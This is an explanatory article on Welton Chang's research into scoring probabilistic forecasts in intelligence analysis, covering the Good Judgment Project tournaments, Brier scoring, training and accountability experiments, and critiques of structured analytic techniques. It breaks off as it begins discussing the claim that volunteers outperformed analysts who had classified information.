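# Welton Chang on forecasting science and national security judgment

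## Welton Chang's case for scored forecasts

Welton Chang is a psychologist and former US defense intelligence analyst who studies how people forecast political events and whether training can improve their forecasts. He and various co-authors argue that intelligence agencies, whose product is largely judgment about the future, could measure the accuracy of those judgments but rarely do. Analysts would attach a probability to each forecast, and the agency would score the probabilities against what happened. With enough scores, the agency could tell which analysts, courses and analytic methods do better than the alternatives, instead of mostly guessing as it does now.

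The idea of scoring forecasts is older than Chang's work on it. Lehner, Michelson and Adelman (2010), in *Measuring the Forecast Accuracy of Intelligence Products*, called for a program of scientific accuracy measurement, which they said many in the intelligence community resisted. Tetlock and Mellers (2011), in *Intelligent Management of Intelligence Agencies*, gave a political reason for such a program: agencies have to predict events that may be inherently unpredictable, and are blamed for both missed threats and false alarms. If both parties agreed on transparent measures of performance, overseers could judge agencies on more than the latest failure and have some assurance that nobody had bent the estimates to suit a policy. Philip Tetlock and Barbara Mellers, psychologists at the University of Pennsylvania, later advised Chang's doctoral work, and one or both of them co-wrote much of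 what Chang has published on the subject. In 2016, Chang and Tetlock complained that existing analytic training "has never been validated against objective benchmarks of good judgment," a line quoted in a U.S. Naval Institute prize essay.

Chang had been through that system himself as a Defense Department analyst and Army officer from 2005 to 2014, with 21 months in Iraq and a year in South Korea, according to the Atlantic Council. He then earned a doctorate in psychology at the University of Pennsylvania, in the laboratory behind the Good Judgment Project (GJP), the forecasting experiment that supplies most of the evidence here. He seems to have been a good forecaster too. The notes to NonProphets' *Welton Chang Interview*, a podcast episode, introduce him as a fellow "Superforecaster", the project's name for its most accurate participants. He went on to work on countering disinformation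 at the Johns Hopkins Applied Physics Laboratory, then became the first chief technology officer of the advocacy group Human Rights First. Dartmouth's Rockefeller Center, in *Welton Chang '05*, lists him as co-founder and chief executive of Pyrra Technologies.

### The forecasting tournaments

The background to the experiment is the Iraq War. In 2002 US intelligence estimates stated with high confidence that Iraq possessed weapons of mass destruction, and the justification for the 2003 invasion depended on that claim. A bipartisan commission later found that there were no such weapons and called the prewar intelligence "dead wrong". As part of its response, the intelligence community created a research agency, the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funded a contest, among other things. The contest's stated aim, quoted in Popular Science's *How a US intelligence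 program created a team of ‘Superforecasters’*, was to "dramatically enhance the accuracy, precision, and timeliness of intelligence forecasts."

Five university-based teams entered. In each of four seasons between September 2011 and mid-2015, forecasters were given 100 to 150 questions that US intelligence agencies considered relevant to national security, such as whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date or whether a no-fly zone would come into force over Syria. The teams submitted probabilities every day and could use any method they liked.

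Tetlock and Mellers's team, the GJP, recruited volunteers through professional societies, alumni associations and blogs, paid them up to $250 a season in gift certificates, and let them choose which questions to answer. In the last two seasons, about 83% of the volunteers were men and two thirds reported some graduate education, so they were not representative of the public. According to the U.S. Naval Institute essay, the team won by such a large margin that IARPA dropped the other four teams after two seasons. Forecasters from those teams joined the GJP's pool.

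Mellers, Tetlock and colleagues (2019), in *Improving the Accuracy of Geopolitical Risk Assessments*, attribute the win to five things. The project looked for talent, and found that better forecasters knew more about politics, scored higher on intelligence tests and changed their minds more readily. The strongest behavioral predictor of accuracy was how often people updated their forecasts. The project gave randomly chosen participants a short course in probabilistic reasoning, which modestly improved their scores. It randomly assigned others to teams, where they could share information and question each other, and the teams beat people working alone in all four seasons. At the end of each season, it put the top 2%, the superforecasters, in elite teams. They did not slide back toward the average the following season, as would be expected if their success had been mostly luck.

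The fifth ingredient was a formula for combining forecasts. It averaged them on a scale of odds, giving more weight to recent forecasts and to people with good records, and then usually moved the result closer to 0 or 1. Each forecaster has only part of the available information and hedges accordingly, so when several people who know different things all say 0.70, their pooled knowledge may justify a forecast well above 0.70. To adjust for this, the formula raised the odds to an exponent that the team estimated from data. With an exponent of 2, for illustration, odds of 7 to 3 become 49 to 9, and 0.70 becomes about 0.84. This method beat a simple average of the control group's forecasts by as much as 60%.

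The victory therefore came from several components working together. It is good evidence that forecasting of this kind can improve a lot, but an agency deciding whether to adopt one component, such as the training, has to look at the randomized comparisons inside the tournament rather than the final standings.

### How the scoring works

The tournaments used the Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950 for weather forecasts. For every possible outcome, take the forecast probability, subtract 1 if the outcome occurred and 0 if it did not, and square the difference. Then add up the squares. On a yes-or-no question where the event happens and the forecaster gave it probability *p*, this comes to

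(*p* − 1)² + ((1 − *p*) − 0)² = 2(1 − *p*)²

In Chang's papers, the score runs from 0 for a perfect forecast to 2 for complete certainty in the wrong answer, and a forecast of 0.50 always gets 0.50. Some researchers halve this score, making the worst possible result 1, so numbers from different studies are not always comparable.

Squaring has a useful consequence. Suppose a forecaster believes the probability is *q* but reports *p*. The score to expect is then

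2(*p* − *q*)² + 2*q*(1 − *q*)

The second term reflects the forecaster's uncertainty about the event, and the forecaster's report can't change it. The first term disappears only when *p* equals *q*. Someone who believes 0.70 but reports 0.90 to sound decisive scores 0.08 worse on average. Statisticians call a rule strictly proper when forecasters can expect their best score only by reporting what they believe. An agency would want such a rule because analysts would otherwise learn to adjust their numbers to improve their scores.

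Timing also affects the score. In Chang's studies a forecast stands until the forecaster changes it or the question closes, and the final score is the average over all those days. Suppose an event happens after 20 days. A forecaster says 0.25 for the first ten days, scoring 1.125 a day, then responds to new evidence and says 0.80 for the last ten, scoring 0.08 a day. The average is 0.60. A colleague who said 0.50 throughout scores 0.50, which is better because lower scores are better. The first forecaster's early error adds more to the average than the later correction takes off, because the penalty rises steeply as a forecast approaches the wrong end of the scale. To draw level, the first forecaster would have had to change the forecast after eight days. This suits intelligence work, where a warning is generally worth more the earlier it comes.

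A good average score can reflect two separate abilities, calibration and resolution. Calibration is how closely stated probabilities match the frequency of events, so events given a 70% probability should happen about 70% of the time. Resolution is the ability to give different probabilities to events that happen and events that do not.

If incumbents in a region lose 30% of elections, a forecaster who always gives them a 0.30 chance of losing is perfectly calibrated but doesn't help distinguish one election from another, and scores 0.42 on average. A second forecaster divides the elections into two equal groups and says 0.60 for one and 0 for the other, and incumbents lose at those rates. This forecaster is also perfectly calibrated, but has much better resolution, which improves the score to 0.24. A third forecaster sorts the elections equally well but says 0.90 instead of 0.60, and loses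 half of that improvement to overconfidence, scoring 0.33. An agency could correct the third forecaster's numbers with simple arithmetic once it had enough of them to see the pattern, but it couldn't do this for the first forecaster, whose number is the same for every election.

Participants chose their own questions, so they could improve their scores by picking easy ones. Chang and his co-authors corrected for this by standardizing scores within each question, which means measuring how far each person's score lay from the average on that question. Lower scores are better, so a 0.30 where the average was 0.50 counts as a better result than a 0.10 where the average was 0.02. They also excluded anyone who had attempted 30 questions or fewer in a season. Standardized scores only compare forecasters with each other, so judging how well the whole group did still requires the raw scores.

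A single forecast's score means little. If an analyst gives a candidate a 70% chance and the candidate loses, the cause may be poor judgment or bad luck, and only a long run of forecasts can separate the two. Jeffrey Friedman and Richard Zeckhauser stress in *Assessing Estimative Accuracy* that accuracy is only one part of an estimate's quality, but they think agencies could evaluate accuracy without major changes to how analysts work.

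### Words against numbers

Scoring forecasts this way requires numerical probabilities, which US intelligence reports usually don't give. A statement that a government "may" fall is consistent with whatever happens next. "Likely" is better but still doesn't determine a score. If the event occurs, an analyst who meant 0.70 should receive 0.18 and an analyst who meant 0.90 should receive 0.02, but readers can't tell which probability the analyst meant.

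Readers also disagree about what words for probability mean. Mellers and colleagues cite research in which the middle half of people's readings of "possible" spanned as much as 43 percentage points. The meaning of a phrase can also depend on the event it describes. Most people take "a good chance" of being assaulted to mean a higher probability than "a good chance" of rain. *The Value of Precision in Probability Assessment*, by Friedman, Baker and colleagues, describes an example from the Bay of Pigs. In 1961 the Joint Chiefs of Staff privately put the odds that Cuban exiles could topple Fidel Castro at about 30%, but wrote to President Kennedy that the plan had "a fair chance of success". The report's author expected people to read this as "not too good", but Kennedy took it as favorable.

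Agencies have tried to standardize the vocabulary. In 2015 the Director of National Intelligence issued standards that tie seven grades of likelihood to numerical ranges, so that "even chance" means 45% to 55%. Analysts also use low, moderate and high confidence, which in principle describe how sound the basis for a judgment is. For example, one can say with high confidence that a fair coin has a 50% chance of landing heads. In practice, analysts mix up likelihood and confidence. The 2017 assessment of Russian interference in the US presidential election included a list of probability terms, but its key judgments contain none of them and rely on "high confidence" and "moderate confidence".

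Vague estimates have a respectable defense. The National Intelligence Council, which produces the major US intelligence estimates, wrote in 2007 that precise numbers "would imply more rigor than we intend." Mark Lowenthal, who wrote a standard textbook on intelligence, asks how a 7-in-10 chance could differ from a 6-in-10 chance, beyond greater conviction. One could also argue that if analysts tend to be overconfident, pulling their estimates back to the middle of a broad category might make them more accurate.

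Friedman and colleagues, who did not include Chang, tested this with the GJP's data. They took 888,328 forecasts by 1,832 people on 380 yes-or-no questions and rounded each forecast to the midpoint of the verbal category it would fall in. With three confidence levels, for instance, everything above 67% became 83.3%. They then compared the Brier scores before and after rounding. To avoid counting related forecasts as independent evidence, they treated the question as the unit of analysis, which cut the sample to 380. The table shows how much worse the scores became, as a mean with the median in brackets.

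| Forecasters | Seven official terms (2015) | Three confidence levels | Two categories, as with "we judge" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.7% (0.9%) | 11.8% (7.3%) | 31.4% (22.1%) |
| Untrained individuals | 0.5% (0.6%) | 5.9% (3.6%) | 15.0% (9.9%) |
| Trained teams | 0.8% (0.9%) | 17.8% (11.0%) | 48.6% (30.1%) |
| Superforecasters | 6.1% (1.7%) | 236.1% (54.7%) | 562.0% (141.7%) |

Rounding made every group less accurate, even the untrained individuals, who might have been expected to gain most from having their overconfidence reduced. Rounding to the official seven-term scale caused a consistent and statistically significant loss of accuracy, but for most forecasters it was under 1%. The serious losses came from rounding to confidence levels and to bare phrases such as "we judge". The best forecasters lost the most, although their average losses exaggerate the effect. Superforecasters'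 scores were often so close to zero that a small absolute change became an enormous percentage, so the medians are a safer guide.

However, the small loss measured by rounding is a best case for words, because it holds only if the reader converts each term back into the exact midpoint of its range. Kennedy plainly did not do this. Any accuracy lost between the writer and the reader adds to that loss.

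The losses did not depend on extreme probabilities or on which scoring rule the researchers chose. People did not have to be unusual to make fine distinctions, and their education and numeracy mattered little compared with skill, effort and training. The study has three main limits. Participants never chose between words and numbers, so the comparison simulates vagueness rather than testing it in an experiment. The average forecast came 76 days before its question closed, so judgments about the next five or ten years remain untested. Every question was also about a future event, whereas the question of Iraq's weapons was about the present. Friedman and colleagues expect precision to help at least as much with questions about the present, because forecasters face the same unknowns as analysts of the present and must also anticipate change, but they had no data to check this.

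## Training analysts to estimate probabilities

*Winning a Geopolitical Forecasting Tournament* (Mellers et al., 2014) points out that governments know little about how to train people to make better numerical forecasts, largely because scientific evaluations of training are expensive, difficult and rare. Many earlier experiments tested students once, after ten or fifteen minutes of instruction about a single bias, so they couldn't show whether any benefit lasted. Their results were also discouraging, as telling people about biases is apparently the least effective way to correct them, though it is the cheapest.

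The GJP could run a better test because it had motivated volunteers, real questions and four years. Chang, Chen and colleagues (2016) reported the results in *Developing expert political judgment*.

### The four-year experiment

New volunteers took tests of reasoning and numeracy. The project then randomly assigned them to training or to an untrained control group. People who returned the next year stayed in the same group. The training changed from year to year but never took more than an hour. The table gives Brier scores, where lower is better, for individuals who passed the 30-question threshold.

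| Year | Untrained: people, mean score | Trained: people, mean score | Improvement |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1, probability training | 152, 0.42 | 119, 0.38 | 10% |
| 1, scenario training | 152, 0.42 | 113, 0.38 | 11% |
| 2 | 194, 0.39 | 205, 0.34 | 12% |
| 3 | 116, 0.34 | 97, 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 131, 0.38 | 102, 0.35 | 7% |

The difference was statistically significant every year but small in absolute terms. On yes-or-no questions, a forecaster who always gave the eventual outcome a probability of about 56% would score 0.39, and one who always gave it about 59% would score 0.34. That still seems a worthwhile gain from less than an hour of training. The trained group was ahead at both the beginning and the end of each year, so the benefit didn't wear off within months.

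Two of the published figures need correcting. The abstract gives the range of improvement as 6 to 11%, but the improvement in year two was 12%. The text on year four gives the trained group a standardized score of −0.01 and the control group −0.08, which would mean that training made people worse forecasters. In the paper's summary table, these scores and the group sizes are the other way round. The trained group also did better in a separate breakdown of that year's newcomers and in a regression that controls for ability. The labels in the text were almost certainly swapped, and the 7% gain stands.

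The results by experience give more reason for caution. Among first-time participants, the trained group did 10% better in year two, 3% better in year three and 7% better in year four, but none of the gains was significant at the usual 5% level. Among veterans, the gains were 13% in year two and 9% in year three, and both were significant. The newcomer groups were small, with as few as 44 trained people, so their gains may have missed significance only because the study lacked statistical power. But the veterans had been in the training group for more than one season, so an agency that runs the course once should probably expect something closer to the newcomers' results.

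The 30-question threshold may also be a weakness. Random assignment makes the groups comparable at the start, but the analysis compares only forecasters who stayed active. If training discouraged some of the weaker forecasters, part of the gain would come from their absence.

### CHAMPS KNOW

The project named the final version of the course CHAMPS KNOW, after the initials of its ten guidelines. Year one used a shorter version, CHAMP, and the project added the political guidelines (KNOW) only in year three. The full course therefore produced the gains of 6% and 7%, and the simpler earlier versions produced the larger ones. The questions and the pool of forecasters also changed, so the additions didn't necessarily make the course less effective.

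In year four, trained forecasters could tick boxes to show which guidelines they had used in their written explanations. They submitted 6,714 explanations, and the researchers compared the accuracy of the accompanying forecasts. The scores below are standardized.

| Guideline | What the forecaster should do | Explanations citing it | Mean score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Comparison classes | Start from how often similar events happen | 580 | 0.17 |
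| Hunt for the right information | Look for evidence that bears on the question | 2,992 | 0.38 |
| Adjust and update | Revise when new evidence justifies it | 1,239 | 0.44 |
| Mathematical and statistical models | Use them where they exist | 453 | 0.26 |
| Post-mortem analysis | Learn from past forecasts | 88 | 1.04 |
| Select | Decide how much effort each question deserves | 330 | 0.26 |
| Know the power players | Work out who matters and what they want | 1,506 | 0.36 |
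| Norms and protocols | Consider how institutions usually behave | 847 | 0.44 |
| Other perspectives | Seek out other political viewpoints | 531 | 0.63 |
| Wildcards | Allow for accidents and surprises | 400 | 0.40 |

To use a comparison class, a forecaster starts with the base rate, meaning how often something has happened in similar cases, and then adjusts for what is special about this one. Chang and his co-authors give the example of Iraq. At the time of the invasion, 8 of 194 countries, or about 4%, had nuclear weapons or were suspected of having them. Adding chemical and biological weapons raises the count to 26 countries, or 13%. In the Middle East alone, the count was 3 of 18, or 17%. The researchers found no record that the analysts who thought Iraqi weapons highly probable had discussed any such rate.

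The adjustment is easiest to calculate in odds. A base rate of 17% is odds of about 1 to 5. Suppose Iraq obstructs weapons inspectors, and an analyst thinks this is four times as likely from a country that is hiding weapons as from one that isn't. Multiplying the odds by four gives 4 to 5, or 44%. For the analyst to reach 95% from the same base rate, the evidence as a whole would have to be 95 times as likely if Iraq had the weapons as if it didn't.

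This calculation wouldn't have proved that Iraq was unarmed. Iraq had used chemical weapons in the 1980s, so one could argue for comparing it with countries that had a history of such programs, where the base rate would be much higher. Choosing the comparison class is a judgment, and often the most important one. But starting from a base rate would have made the analysts say how strong their evidence had to be.

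Of the ten guidelines, only comparison classes was significantly associated with better accuracy. Post-mortems and other perspectives were significantly associated with worse accuracy, though for post-mortems this is probably because people conduct them after a bad forecast. When the researchers excluded those two and compared the rest in groups, the probability guidelines were associated with better scores, while the political ones had no association with accuracy.

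This evidence doesn't justify cutting the course down to comparison classes. Forecasters reported their own reasoning and chose which guidelines to use, so those who used base rates may have been better forecasters already. Explanations with no guideline ticked had a mean score of 0.37, slightly better than the 0.42 for those with at least one, while the control group's explanations scored 0.49. The benefit of the course evidently didn't depend on citing it. The project never randomly assigned people to the political guidelines alone, so it has no direct test of whether they help. The data do suggest a gap in practice, since fewer than one explanation in ten mentioned the guideline that looked most useful.

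### Practice and ability

Part of the gain may have come from effort. Trained and untrained forecasters made about the same number of forecasts in total, but the trained group made more on each question, as they returned to questions and revised their estimates. In year three, they averaged 4.27 forecasts per question, against 1.90 for the control group. The researchers tested whether training improved accuracy because it encouraged this habit, and wrote that the results from three of the four years supported the idea.

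The reported tests support this in only two of the four years, because the indirect effect was significant in years one and three but not in years two and four. Even then, it was only 0.02 on the standardized scale, compared with a total gap between the groups of around 0.1. People also chose how often to update, so the better forecasters may just have been more diligent. Spending an earlier year in the tournament did not by itself bring a significant improvement.

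Cognitive ability predicted accuracy in all four years, but measures of motivation, such as grit, generally didn't. After the first year, there was no sign that training helped people with higher cognitive ability more or less than others, so an agency could expect to benefit from both selecting people for ability and training them. However, training, practice, ability and motivation together accounted for only 10 to 20% of the variation in accuracy among forecasters.

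### The trouble with year one

In year one, one group learned the probability guidelines and another took scenario training, which the project had modeled closely on what intelligence agencies already taught. In scenario training, participants learned to question their assumptions, identify the main causes, and imagine the best and worst cases. It worked as well as probability training, with no significant difference between them, which complicates the case for replacing existing intelligence training.

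The scenario course wasn't purely traditional, because it also taught people to make their probabilities add up and to give a range for the possible outcomes. This content, which the two courses shared, may explain the result. Or perhaps any sensible short course makes people think harder, in which case the details of the training matter less than the project implied. The experiment can't rule out this second explanation, because the control group received no training, not even an irrelevant lesson of the same length. In year two the project merged the two courses, and it never ran the comparison again.

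The results also come from unusually keen volunteers rather than working analysts. They can't show whether professionals would gain less, because they already know some of the material, or more, because they would have time to practice and a manager who expected them to use what they learned.

### The argument against existing training

Chang and Tetlock had criticized the existing courses earlier in 2016, in *Rethinking the Training of Intelligence Analysts*. After the failures over September 11 and Iraq, US intelligence had taught analysts to guard against cognitive biases. Chang and Tetlock welcomed the effort but thought it rested on outdated psychology. In a passage quoted in the U.S. Naval Institute essay, they say the training produced "a defensive mindset aimed at avoiding mistakes", and that analysts should instead try to reduce uncertainty as aggressively as possible. The courses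 warned against overconfidence and rigidity but neglected underconfidence and changing one's mind too readily. Chang and Tetlock wanted agencies to adopt content that had passed scientific tests, keep updating it, and reward analysts for accuracy rather than for following the guidelines.

Two years later, Chang, Berdini, Mandel and Tetlock examined the methods that analysts learn in these courses. *Restructuring Structured Analytic Techniques in Intelligence* (2018) makes two main criticisms of these step-by-step procedures for reducing bias, which Congress had made mandatory in 2004.

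Training that corrects one bias can cause the opposite one. Suppose two analysts both assign 90% probabilities to events, but the first analyst's events happen 75% of the time and the second's happen 90% of the time. After a warning about overconfidence, both lower their estimates to 75%. The first analyst's expected Brier score improves by 0.045, and the second's worsens by the same amount. Their average accuracy hasn't changed, and the agency won't know this unless it scores their forecasts.

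Mandel, Karvetski and Dhami (2018), in *Boosting intelligence analysts' judgment accuracy*, cite research that found analysts' strategic forecasts to be underconfident. Much of the error disappeared when researchers moved the probabilities closer to 0 or 1. This is also a problem for Chang's own course, because training helped the GJP's volunteers partly by reducing their overconfidence, which people who are already too cautious don't need.

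The other argument is about noise, the random variation that leads two analysts to judge the same evidence differently, or one analyst to judge it differently from one week to the next. Structured techniques usually break a problem into parts. Chang and his co-authors argue that each added step is another chance for inconsistency, and that nobody had tested the assumption that breaking a problem up makes judgment more reliable.

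The best-known technique, Analysis of Competing Hypotheses (ACH), shows how this could happen. The analyst draws a table with hypotheses in the columns and evidence in the rows, then rates how consistent each item is with each hypothesis, from −2 to 2. Only the negative ratings are added up, and the analyst favors the hypothesis with the least evidence against it. Suppose five items count mildly against hypothesis A, at −1 each, and three items count more strongly against hypothesis B. An analyst who readily gives ratings of −2 scores A at −5 and B at −6, and prefers A. Another analyst who sees the evidence the same way but reserves −2 for extreme cases scores A at −5 and B at −3, and prefers B. The example comes from Mandel and colleagues, who print the two rankings the wrong way round, though this doesn't affect the point.

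Breaking a problem up can also reduce noise, because independent errors in different parts tend to cancel out. We would need to test whether it helps or hurts on balance. A later reanalysis of the tournament data gives some reason to take noise seriously. According to the blog Commoncog, it showed that most of the GJP's methods had worked by reducing noise, rather than by removing biases or helping people notice subtle signals. But this doesn't establish whether ACH adds noise.

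### The case for structured techniques

Defenders of structured techniques say that critics judge the techniques by the wrong standard. Richards Heuer, the former CIA officer who developed ACH, and Randolph Pherson argue in their textbook, excerpted in *Notes on Structured Analytic Techniques for Intelligence Analysis* (2021), that the techniques set out an analyst's thinking so that others can review and criticize it. Kristian Gustafson, an intelligence scholar who has advised the UK government, calls them "thinking tools" in an article for Centrum Balticum and argues that they are worth having even if they improve accuracy only modestly. A commander can examine the assumptions behind a structured assessment but can't audit an expert's intuition, even if it is right. The written record also helps an agency learn from its mistakes.

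This is a good argument, because a score can show that an analyst was wrong but not why, and some decisions have to be made long before a score is available. But researchers can also measure transparency, and agencies have made little effort to do so. *Assessing the Value of Structured Analytic Techniques in the U.S. Intelligence Community* (Artner, Girven and Bruce, 2017), a RAND Corporation study, reviewed a limited sample of intelligence publications. The minority that used structured techniques covered a broader range of outcomes and implications than the others. In some of them, though, the key assumptions and the logic of the technique were not transparent, even though transparency is the benefit that defenders emphasize most.

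Agencies also promote the techniques as a way to get the answer right. A 2009 US government manual called ACH "highly effective" for handling large amounts of data but cited no evidence. Heuer himself doubted that ACH needed experimental testing, because he thought common sense was enough to show that it would generally improve analysis.

### A test on working analysts

Mandel and colleagues ran such a test with 50 UK intelligence analysts, who had 14 months' experience on average. They randomly assigned half to learn ACH and use it on a problem. The other half worked on the same problem however they liked and took the ACH course afterward.

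The problem asked analysts to estimate the probability that a detained man belonged to each of four tribes in a fictional region. They knew that the tribes made up 5%, 20%, 30% and 45% of the population. They also had twelve facts about the man, such as his age group and languages, and knew how common each was in every tribe. The researchers calculated the correct answers with Bayes' rule, treating the twelve facts as independent. Together, the facts were 2.25 times as likely for a member of the second-largest tribe as for a member of the largest. This outweighed the largest tribe's greater share of the population, so the correct probabilities were 46% for the second-largest tribe and 31% for the largest.

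ACH didn't make the analysts more accurate. The average error was 0.26 in the ACH group and 0.21 in the control group, while random answers would have given 0.33. The difference between the groups was not statistically significant, so it doesn't establish that ACH made analysts less accurate. ACH also didn't help them rank the tribes in the right order. Both groups made the elementary mistake of giving four probabilities that didn't add up to 100%. The total averaged 177% with ACH and 154% without it.

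Analysts who used ACH were much better at judging which facts were informative. Their ratings had an average correlation of 0.68 with the correct values, against 0.17 in the control group. But this didn't improve their probability estimates. The researchers suspect that ACH focuses analysts on one piece of evidence at a time, then combines the pieces with a crude rule that ignores all evidence supporting a hypothesis.

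Simple arithmetic worked better. The researchers first adjusted each analyst's probabilities so that they added up to 100%. If an analyst had said 20%, 30%, 40% and 30%, the researchers would subtract five points from each. This cut the average error by 35%, from 0.23 to 0.15. Averaging the adjusted answers of all 50 analysts brought it down to 0.09, a total reduction of 61%. Averaging just three analysts' answers gave most of the benefit of averaging, so an agency wouldn't need 50 people on every question.

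The 61% is less impressive than it looks, because averaging reduced the error of randomly generated answers by a similar amount. Averaging pulls extreme numbers toward the middle, and the correct answers here were not very extreme. An analyst who ignored all twelve facts and gave the tribes' population shares as the answer would have had an average error of about 0.10, nearly as good as the adjusted average of 50 professionals, but would have named the wrong tribe as most likely. Averaging improved the ranking of the tribes for the real analysts' answers but not for the random ones, so the analysts did have some information to pool.

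Defenders of ACH can fairly object that real intelligence problems don't come with exact percentages and a complete list of hypotheses. Mandel and colleagues answer that a method that fails on an easy problem is unlikely to succeed on a hard one. I'm not sure that follows, since ACH is partly meant to help people think of hypotheses and organize messy evidence, and the researchers had already done both for the participants.

 

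More recent work hasn't filled this gap. Gustafson reports that his 2025 study of UK intelligence products found structured reasoning more reliable and more useful to military readers when the writers also used standard terms for probability and confidence, but he doesn't explain in his article how the study measured reliability. Stebbins, Dictus and Gistaro (2026) argue in *Aligning Forecasting Methods to Support Intelligence Community Analytic Tradecraft* for using forecasting methods and structured techniques together, but they don't test the combination. The GJP came close to testing it in its second year, when it merged scenario and probability training into one course and recorded its largest gain.

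## Accountability and accuracy tracking in intelligence agencies

Intelligence agencies already hold analysts to account for their reasoning by having managers and colleagues question drafts before they go out. In the experience of Lehner and colleagues, many people in US intelligence would rather judge analysis by such review than by measuring its accuracy. Psychologists call this process accountability, because people answer for how they reasoned regardless of the outcome, and distinguish it from outcome accountability, where people answer for whether they turned out to be right. Chang, Atanasov and colleagues (2017) compared the two during the GJP's fourth season in *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty*.

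### Answering for reasoning or for results

Most earlier research favored process accountability. In experiments, people who had to answer for results worried about being judged, stuck with failing investments and thought in less complex ways. One pair of researchers likened outcome accountability to shouting "get a hit" at a baseball batter, which adds pressure but no guidance. However, these experiments usually lasted a single session, so participants had no time to learn from their results. The tasks were also fairly predictable, so good practice usually led to a good answer, which is not true of political forecasting. Chang and his co-authors expected process accountability to help at first, by protecting people from common mistakes, and outcome accountability to work better in the long run, by leaving them free to find out what worked.

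The researchers randomly assigned 1,850 volunteers to process, outcome or combined accountability. Some worked alone and others in teams. Everyone took a 90-minute version of the CHAMPS KNOW course and could then forecast on up to 137 questions over ten months.

People in the outcome group received a Brier score and their ranking whenever one of their questions closed, about three times a month. People in the process group learned how events had turned out but didn't see their Brier scores until the season ended. They received a monthly process score out of 100. Half of it was based on habits that had been associated with accuracy in earlier seasons, such as updating often and linking to sources. The other half came from trained forecasters outside the experiment, who rated how useful each written explanation was and how well it applied the course. About eleven people rated each explanation.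 The combined group received both kinds of score, with equal weight.

The researchers averaged each group's forecasts and scored the averages. They also recorded how often people revised a forecast after reading a group's explanations.

| Accountability | Brier score of the group's average forecast | Readings that led to a revision |
|---|---|---|
| Outcome | 0.277 | 8.2% |
| Combined | 0.297 | 9.9% |
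| Process | 0.330 | 10.6% |

The outcome group's averaged forecasts were 16% more accurate than the process group's. Among individual forecasters the gap was much smaller, at 0.018, and it disappeared on an alternative measure of error. Individuals in the two groups were about equally accurate on early questions, where process accountability had been expected to have an advantage, and those in the outcome group were more accurate on later ones. Individuals in the combined group were about as accurate as those in the outcome group throughout.

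Process accountability made people better at sharing what they knew: their explanations persuaded more readers to revise their forecasts. Those revisions moved closer to the truth 85% of the time, whichever group had written the explanation. That works out to about 90 improved forecasts per 1,000 readings of the process group's explanations, compared with 70 for the outcome group's.

In all three groups, people who reported using more of the course's guidelines were more accurate, yet the group with the strongest incentive to use them was the least accurate. This result should worry anyone who designs a review system. Good forecasters may update often and cite sources because they are curious about the question, and rewarding other people for these habits can produce them without making those people curious.

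Chang and his co-authors also report results for a control group that wasn't held accountable. The average of its forecasts scored 0.411, worse than the 0.282 of an outcome-accountable group on the same platform. This is the largest difference in the study but the weakest evidence. The researchers describe assignment on that platform as random in one passage, but in two others they say that assignment to the control group wasn't random, and they warn that the groups were poorly matched. The control group also received no training or feedback. The lack of training probably matters little, since another outcome-accountable group without training scored 0.269, no worse than the trained one. But the lack of feedback could matter a great deal, so we can't tell whether the accountable group did better because of accountability or feedback.

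Training showed no benefit here, while the GJP reported a 7% improvement in individual scores for the same season. Averaging a whole group's forecasts may already remove much of the error that training corrects, which could explain the difference. If so, an agency that pools its analysts' forecasts should expect less benefit from training them.

If an agency reviews reasoning but never scores results, the experiment supports adding scores and keeping the review. Combined accountability kept about 70% of the gain in persuasiveness and only slightly reduced accuracy. But the volunteers had more than 130 clear-cut questions and quick feedback, and their careers didn't depend on the scores. An analyst who covers one country and forecasts a year ahead would learn much more slowly. The researchers also tested only one version of process accountability, and a monthly score is a poor substitute for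 questioning by a skeptical manager. Among people working alone, 86% of the outcome group and 78% of the process group stayed to the end, a difference that may have affected the comparison in either direction.

### Canada's forecasting record

A Canadian agency has shown that real intelligence forecasts can be scored for accuracy. In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, Mandel and Barnes (2014) studied reports that 15 analysts wrote between 2005 and 2011 for the Middle East and Africa division of the government's strategic assessment unit. In internal drafts, the analysts gave each forecast a probability on a nine-point scale from 0 to 10 out of 10, but these numbers did not appear in the finished reports.

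The researchers began with 3,881 judgments. About 60% were plain forecasts, 15% were conditional ("if X happens, Y is likely") and 25% explained past or current events. Some of the plain forecasts used words such as "could", which can't be converted into a number, and others were too vague to check against what happened. After these and a few other exclusions, 1,514 forecasts remained. Two outside experts decided what had happened in each case.

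The analysts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases. Their Brier score was 0.148 on a scale from 0 to 2, while someone who always gave the overall frequency of events as the probability would have scored 0.48. When the researchers put the ambiguous outcomes back in, the analysts' score worsened only to 0.18. Senior analysts separated events from non-events better than junior ones.

These numbers can't be compared with the GJP's because the tournament's organizers picked questions whose answers were uncertain, whereas analysts write whatever forecasts their readers need, including easy ones. The coding is also somewhat noisy. The two experts disagreed on 10% of the 50 forecasts they both judged, which is large relative to the 6% error rate, although some of the disagreements may have concerned ambiguous cases that the main analysis left out.

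When the analysts erred, they were mostly underconfident, especially on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes corrected this with the same kind of formula that the GJP used, raising the odds to a power, in this case 2.2, so that a forecast of 75% becomes 92%. The correction cut the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 percentage points to 4.2. But they chose the exponent using the same forecasts they then corrected, so it would probably do less well on new ones. A simpler version keeps to the agency's nine-point scale, but no agency should want to publish its results, because it turns every 90% into 100%.

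In a later study, *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence* (2017), Mandel and Barnes examined 3,622 forecasts that used words such as "likely". They could convert and code 2,013 of them, and again found good calibration and resolution, along with underconfidence.

The Canadian results complicate the case for outcome accountability, because these analysts did well without systematic feedback on their accuracy. Mandel and Barnes suggest that having to defend forecasts to managers and other skeptical readers made the analysts careful, which supports ordinary review. However, the same pressure may have made them too timid, and the managers had not corrected this. The researchers found the pattern when they scored all 1,514 forecasts together, because a single cautious forecast does not look like a mistake.

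### Did volunteers beat analysts with secrets?

The best-known claim about the GJP is that its forecasters did about 30% better than intelligence analysts who had classified information. The Washington Post columnist David Ignatius reported a version of it in November 2013. *Evidence on good forecasting practices from the Good Judgment Project* (Kokotajlo, 2019) quotes Tetlock, who puts the margin at "25 or 30 percent" over a prediction market inside the intelligence community.

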